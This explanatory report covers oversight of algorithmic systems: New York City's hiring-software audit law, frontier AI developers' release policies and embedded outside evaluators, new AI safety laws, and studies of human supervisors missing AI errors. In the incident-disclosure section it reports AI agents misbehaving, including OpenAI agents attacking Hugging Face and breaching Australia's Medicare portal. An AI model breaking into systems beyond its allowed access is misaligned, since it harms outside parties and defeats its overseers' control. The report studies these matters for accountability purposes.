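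## New York City's published audits of hiring software

New York City makes employers publish test results, which the EU's register omits, for the software that screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, an employer may use a ranking program once an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website and notified candidates. No official has to approve the program or review the results first. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after rewriting its detailed rules twice.

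### What an employer must do

The law covers software that uses statistics, machine learning or other AI to give candidates a score, category, ranking or recommendation, if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The rules, printed with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), define that phrase narrowly as relying on the output alone, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's ranking more weight than the interview therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same program but weighs the two equally does not.

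The law does not cover programs that search for people who have not yet applied, or jobs with no tie to an office in the city.

The audit must be less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, which several employers may pool, but may use test data if there are too few records. The published summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

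Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but employers do not have to offer one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year would cost about $547,500 at the top rate.

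### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The tool in the example falls below 0.8. Local Law 144 does not mention this threshold, and the city's guidance says the law requires no action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

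A pass mark would have been hard to set fairly, because impact ratios from small samples are unreliable. With 200 applicants of each sex, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.67 runs from 0.47 to 0.94. At that sample size, a tool with a true selection rate of 25% for both men and women would still produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a gap among the top candidates, who are often the only ones an employer interviews. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and men's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

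Nor does the ratio measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose people by lottery would score close to 1.

### Searching 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large check on whether employers obeyed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

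| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The search would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants, because the students did not apply for any jobs. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses.

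The 95% of employers in the table with no posted audit are not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that falls outside the law's definition. It may also have hidden the audit deep in its site, be waiting for an auditor, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The compliance rate was 5% if all 267 employers with city jobs used a covered tool, and 100% if only the 14 that posted audits did.

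The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside those companies can check this, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

### Why an employer might keep an audit to itself

Publishing a low ratio carries a legal risk because a rejected applicant or a federal investigator can cite it in a lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

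Large class actions can cost far more than the city's fines, but the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias cost the tutoring company iTutorGroup $365,000 in 2023, less than a year of maximum city fines. The fines deter little mainly because the city has rarely imposed any.

The legal risk has since shifted from federal to state law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which allege harm to a group and don't require proof of intent. In December New York State wrote such claims explicitly into its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A published ratio is therefore still useful to a New York applicant's lawyer.

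### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The team published its data and code.

Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 published ratios were that low. The results are closer than they appear, because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and are spread at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. Both studies cover only audits that employers were willing to publish.

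Missing data may matter more than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknowns outnumbered everyone else. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would drop to 54 in 300 and the ratio to 0.6. On that worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

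Some audits could not have found bias because they used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, which do not reflect how the tool treats real people. Pooling data from several employers causes a milder problem, since readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but most of the results it removes are for Indigenous applicants, so nobody learns how the tools treat them.

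The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit like this would not have caught iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

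DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The companies' names came from the Cornell and ACLU research, and all 32 had published an audit. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not show what employers that had published no audit were doing.

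Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. DCWP promised to route complaints properly, track whether audits are up to date, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

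DCWP's resources have since grown. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the agency announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026, and the mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The agency also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers or consumers. Its biggest case of the year, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. Hiring software could get similar attention, but the new division will have to look for employers that have posted nothing, which DCWP declined to do in 2025.

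Applicants might also do some of the enforcement. The POWER Act, a bill the mayor announced in October, would let people and nonprofits sue over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful business practices (Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026)). To sue, an applicant would still need to know that an employer had used a tool.

### The case for the law, and ways to repair it

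Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it makes employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still uses them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helps applicants, because human recruiters also discriminate and nobody publishes their impact ratios. The law has also created a market for algorithm auditing, and researchers have used the published audits to expose its faults. The law requires an outside auditor and published figures, neither of which the EU will require for most hiring tools.

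The most useful change would be to broaden the law's definition of covered tools. Wright and colleagues would include any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Far fewer employers could then decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so a missing audit would be much stronger evidence that an employer had broken the law. The drawback is that some employers would have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions, and would lose an incentive to rely on those tools less.

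Both research teams want employers to file audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and saw new ones replace old ones at the same web address, so they would also require employers to keep past audits online and state the tool's version. These requirements would cost little and are hard to object to.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is more difficult. Fair tools would often fail it by chance unless the rule also set a minimum sample size, and employers would have more reason to choose flattering data. Wright and colleagues also raise a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for what they publish. Employers would probably then publish more bad results, but applicants rejected by a biased tool could lose evidence.

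### Registers of government algorithms

A central register can still have missing entries. New York City already publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, under a separate measure, Local Law 35. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told City & State (2026) that the March edition had a record number of tools. Agencies report their own tools, so the record number could reflect more tools or better reporting.

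Britain made a similar register compulsory for central government departments in 2024. By January 2025 it held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, although the government has hundreds of public bodies. As in New York, a reader cannot tell whether a department with no record has no tools or has not filed. But anyone can quickly count the British records, and officials can see which departments have none and follow up with them.

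## How frontier AI developers decide on release

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write the test for releasing a model, run it and judge the result. This gives them even more freedom than New York City's employers, who can decide that the city's audit law doesn't cover their hiring software. No US regulator has to approve frontier models before release, and the evaluations that the White House set up in June 2026 are voluntary.

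Most frontier AI developers publish a policy on how they will decide whether to release a model. In February 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These policies follow a common scheme. The developer picks the dangers it considers catastrophic, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or carries out major cyberattacks. For each danger it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious, and runs evaluations to test how close the model has come. The developer promises that if a model crosses a threshold, it will add safeguards before releasing the model and, for the gravest dangers, before training it further. It also publishes a report on the model, often called a system card.

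Passing these gates means something narrower than in medicine or aviation, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. IDx-DR reads photographs from one camera and Nolla's AI chooses among eight acne treatments, so a trial can sample the cases each will be used for. People ask a chatbot for tax advice, computer code and help with a rash. Developers therefore use the gates to show that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, not that it does each job well. A model that passes every gate can still give dangerous medical advice.

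Counting clean cases also works poorly here. If 10,000 attempts to get forbidden help from a model all fail, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate of such attempts below 0.03%. But a determined person will keep trying approaches the tests didn't include, and can share any that works.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the policy's stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

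The most important evaluation concerned biological weapons. Anthropic gave people a planning task, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The company had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for the new model, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it, and under the policy that uncertainty was enough to require the stronger protections. These included classifiers (separate AI programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content) and tighter security against theft of the model.

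Staff had to write one report on the model's capabilities and another on whether the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then made the decision. They had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. They also had to seek comments from experts, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the decision.

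Counting doubt against the model is a sensible rule for a danger that nobody can measure well, but the developer can change its own policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define Level 4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before it reached Level 3. It released Claude Opus 4 without setting out those warning signs in detail. The company told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained capability thresholds for Level 4.

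Safeguards can also fail after the release decision. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its classifiers had contained a gap for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders could hardly have found this gap themselves. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but now thinks they contain a lot of new information the company did not have to reveal (*Anthropic Risk Report*).

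A third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, relies more on such reports and less on conditions that could stop the company from going ahead. In a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complains that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a real problem, but any company could cite it whenever its own threshold became inconvenient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Claude Mythos model.

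### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

| | Anthropic (2025 version) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds tied to numbered safety levels | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical capability levels" |
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
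| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A company governance body, which reviews a safety case |

OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and requires safeguards before such a model is released. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. In July 2026 the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High for self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI has put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while smaller runs continue.

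OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Stating this in advance is more candid than dropping a commitment later, but it still lets another company's conduct lower OpenAI's standard.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, most closely resembles California's rules for driverless cars. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. For levels that concern AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale use inside Google. Unlike California's DMV, the governance body is part of the company whose product it reviews.

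A buyer cannot tell from the ratings whether a "High" model from OpenAI is more dangerous than a Level 3 model from Anthropic, because each company chose its own tests and set its own thresholds.

### From internal use to the public

A frontier model's first users are the developer's own staff. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and was using them internally before any release. A check required only for release does not prevent harm during this stage, such as a model working as an agent breaking into an outside computer system. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was inadequate for this reason.

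The next stage is release to selected customers. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the US government. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the government had asked for this limited preview. OpenAI attributed the phased release partly to uncertainty and partly to the model's "step change in capabilities". It published the full system card on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

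A preview like this provides little evidence about misuse, because the company picks partners it trusts not to misuse the model. OpenAI also did not commit in advance to a result that would have stopped the public release.

METR also tested the strongest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the test.

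### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Worry about AI spread after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

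The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters account in which two people familiar with the negotiations said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

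Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. It sorts them into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier and works almost as staff do, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

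OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

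| Evaluator | Access | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow categories of information, defined in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication |
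| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information; also what staff say in conversation, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, OpenAI's alignment tests and safety case documents | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

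METR may state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Apollo and Transluce may explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI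 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the four projects but saw a larger gap, since none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Who pays the evaluators is another difficulty. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and conceded that pooled or government money would be better. Boeing also paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA, but they acted under a regulator's authority.

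### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviewers have already corrected Anthropic more than once. Its February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

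For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but such estimates are weak evidence because METR had previously found that people answer these surveys inaccurately.

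METR could compare these findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August, which described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was compatible with that figure, but few readers would have guessed a number so close to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

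Anthropic's policy contains thresholds for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had also crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The outside review came before this statement, but only Anthropic could declare that the threshold had been met.

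### The dispute over redaction

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR worries about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is stronger because, unlike drug trial results, which help hospitals,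 published methods for faster AI research could do irreversible harm.

The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which is the extrinsic trust that Jacovi and Miller describe, so METR's independence matters a great deal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government with legal power over the bank. Still, METR has twice published criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, which is stronger evidence for its independence than its staff's social ties are against it.

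A regulator can review evidence without making it public. The FDA, for example, reads drug companies' confidential files and can refuse approval based on them. A public body with the same access to frontier developers' files could check METR's evidence without revealing it to competitors.

Developers also have a case for setting their own thresholds. They know the models best, the science of evaluation changes quickly, and a legislature that wrote a test into law in 2024 would have chosen one that today's models pass easily. Anthropic's models have already reached the ceiling of its own task-based tests of automated research. This supports the argument against fixed tests, but it also weakens the case for leaving the decision to developers, because once models max out the tests, the decision rests on the judgement of people whose company gains from a release.

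### Laws and pledges

Governments have mostly chosen to require that developers publish policies, report incidents and keep their promises, without setting the thresholds themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, as agreed at signing in December 2025 | Published July 2025; the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |
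| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish safety protocols and follow them | Write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

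SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, which was previously a voluntary policy. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Large developers must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify what they remove. A $1 million fine is small for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

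The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. US state laws may not last in their present form. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of them.

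The newest federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards are settled. OpenAI counts its four assessments towards the accord. Transluce's six-week assessment will end in mid-January and Apollo's four-month assessment will end after that, so both will finish after the first deadline.

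### How much developers have disclosed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because of tougher questions and new companies in the sample. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies need to give specifics to score well. OpenAI scored zero for describing how it acquires data, although it had explained that it trains its models on public information, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*). Most of the questions concern data, computing power and use, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

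*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) compared 16 companies' public conduct with the promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average company earned just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting the files that contain a model. The study could count only what companies disclosed, and companies have some reason not to describe their security, so a zero may reflect missing disclosure rather than poor security. Other lapses are easier to see, such as Google publishing its first safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public in March 2025.

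Companies find it harder to disclose incidents than to publish planned reports, because they have something to lose. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and the larger is an allegation that OpenAI can contest in court.

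In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As with Cruise's incomplete account of its crash, officials depended on the company for facts about harm to the public.

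The new laws would probably not have shortened the delay. California's SB 53 mostly limits "critical safety incidents" to cases involving death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the reports go to the state. New York's law had not taken effect, and reports under the EU's rules go to European authorities. Nolla, by contrast, must tell Utah's regulators within 24 hours if its acne software causes a severe reaction. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent breaks into would cover the Medicare case without requiring developers to reveal how they train their models.

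## Whether trained operators catch AI errors

Outside evaluators can test a frontier model before release, but most regimes rely on a person to catch an AI system's errors once it is in use. Utah's reviewing physicians do this job, as will the overseers that EU employers must appoint. The job is hardest for the safety driver of a self-driving car, who may have nothing to correct for hours.

### The crash in Tempe

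On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and did not correctly predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact, and relied on the driver to step in. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

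The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Lack of training does not explain why Uber's test driver failed to prevent the crash. The company's course lasted at least three weeks and included closed-track practice with motorised pedestrian dummies, a written test, a driving test and a period with a mentor. The NTSB ruled out the driver's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It blamed her distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less closely because it rarely fails. The research it cited found that people are worse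 at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less watchful.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber still found 18 operators who had broken its phone ban, despite checking infrequently. About five months before the crash, it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

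After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. They are hard to evaluate from Uber's later record, though, because the company resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

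A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis has to give an answer in every case, so inattention is less of a danger than automation bias. The most direct test of whether training protects against it is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the doctors were offered ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the others were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

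The doctors could ignore the AI, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

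These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered performance by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not remove the problem. No group worked without AI either, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

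Access to a mostly sound AI is still valuable. Fifty-eight AI-trained doctors completed an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Those who could consult a chatbot scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. This makes oversight harder, because a doctor who knows that the AI usually does better has good reason to defer to it, and deferring lets its errors through.

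Experience offers some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

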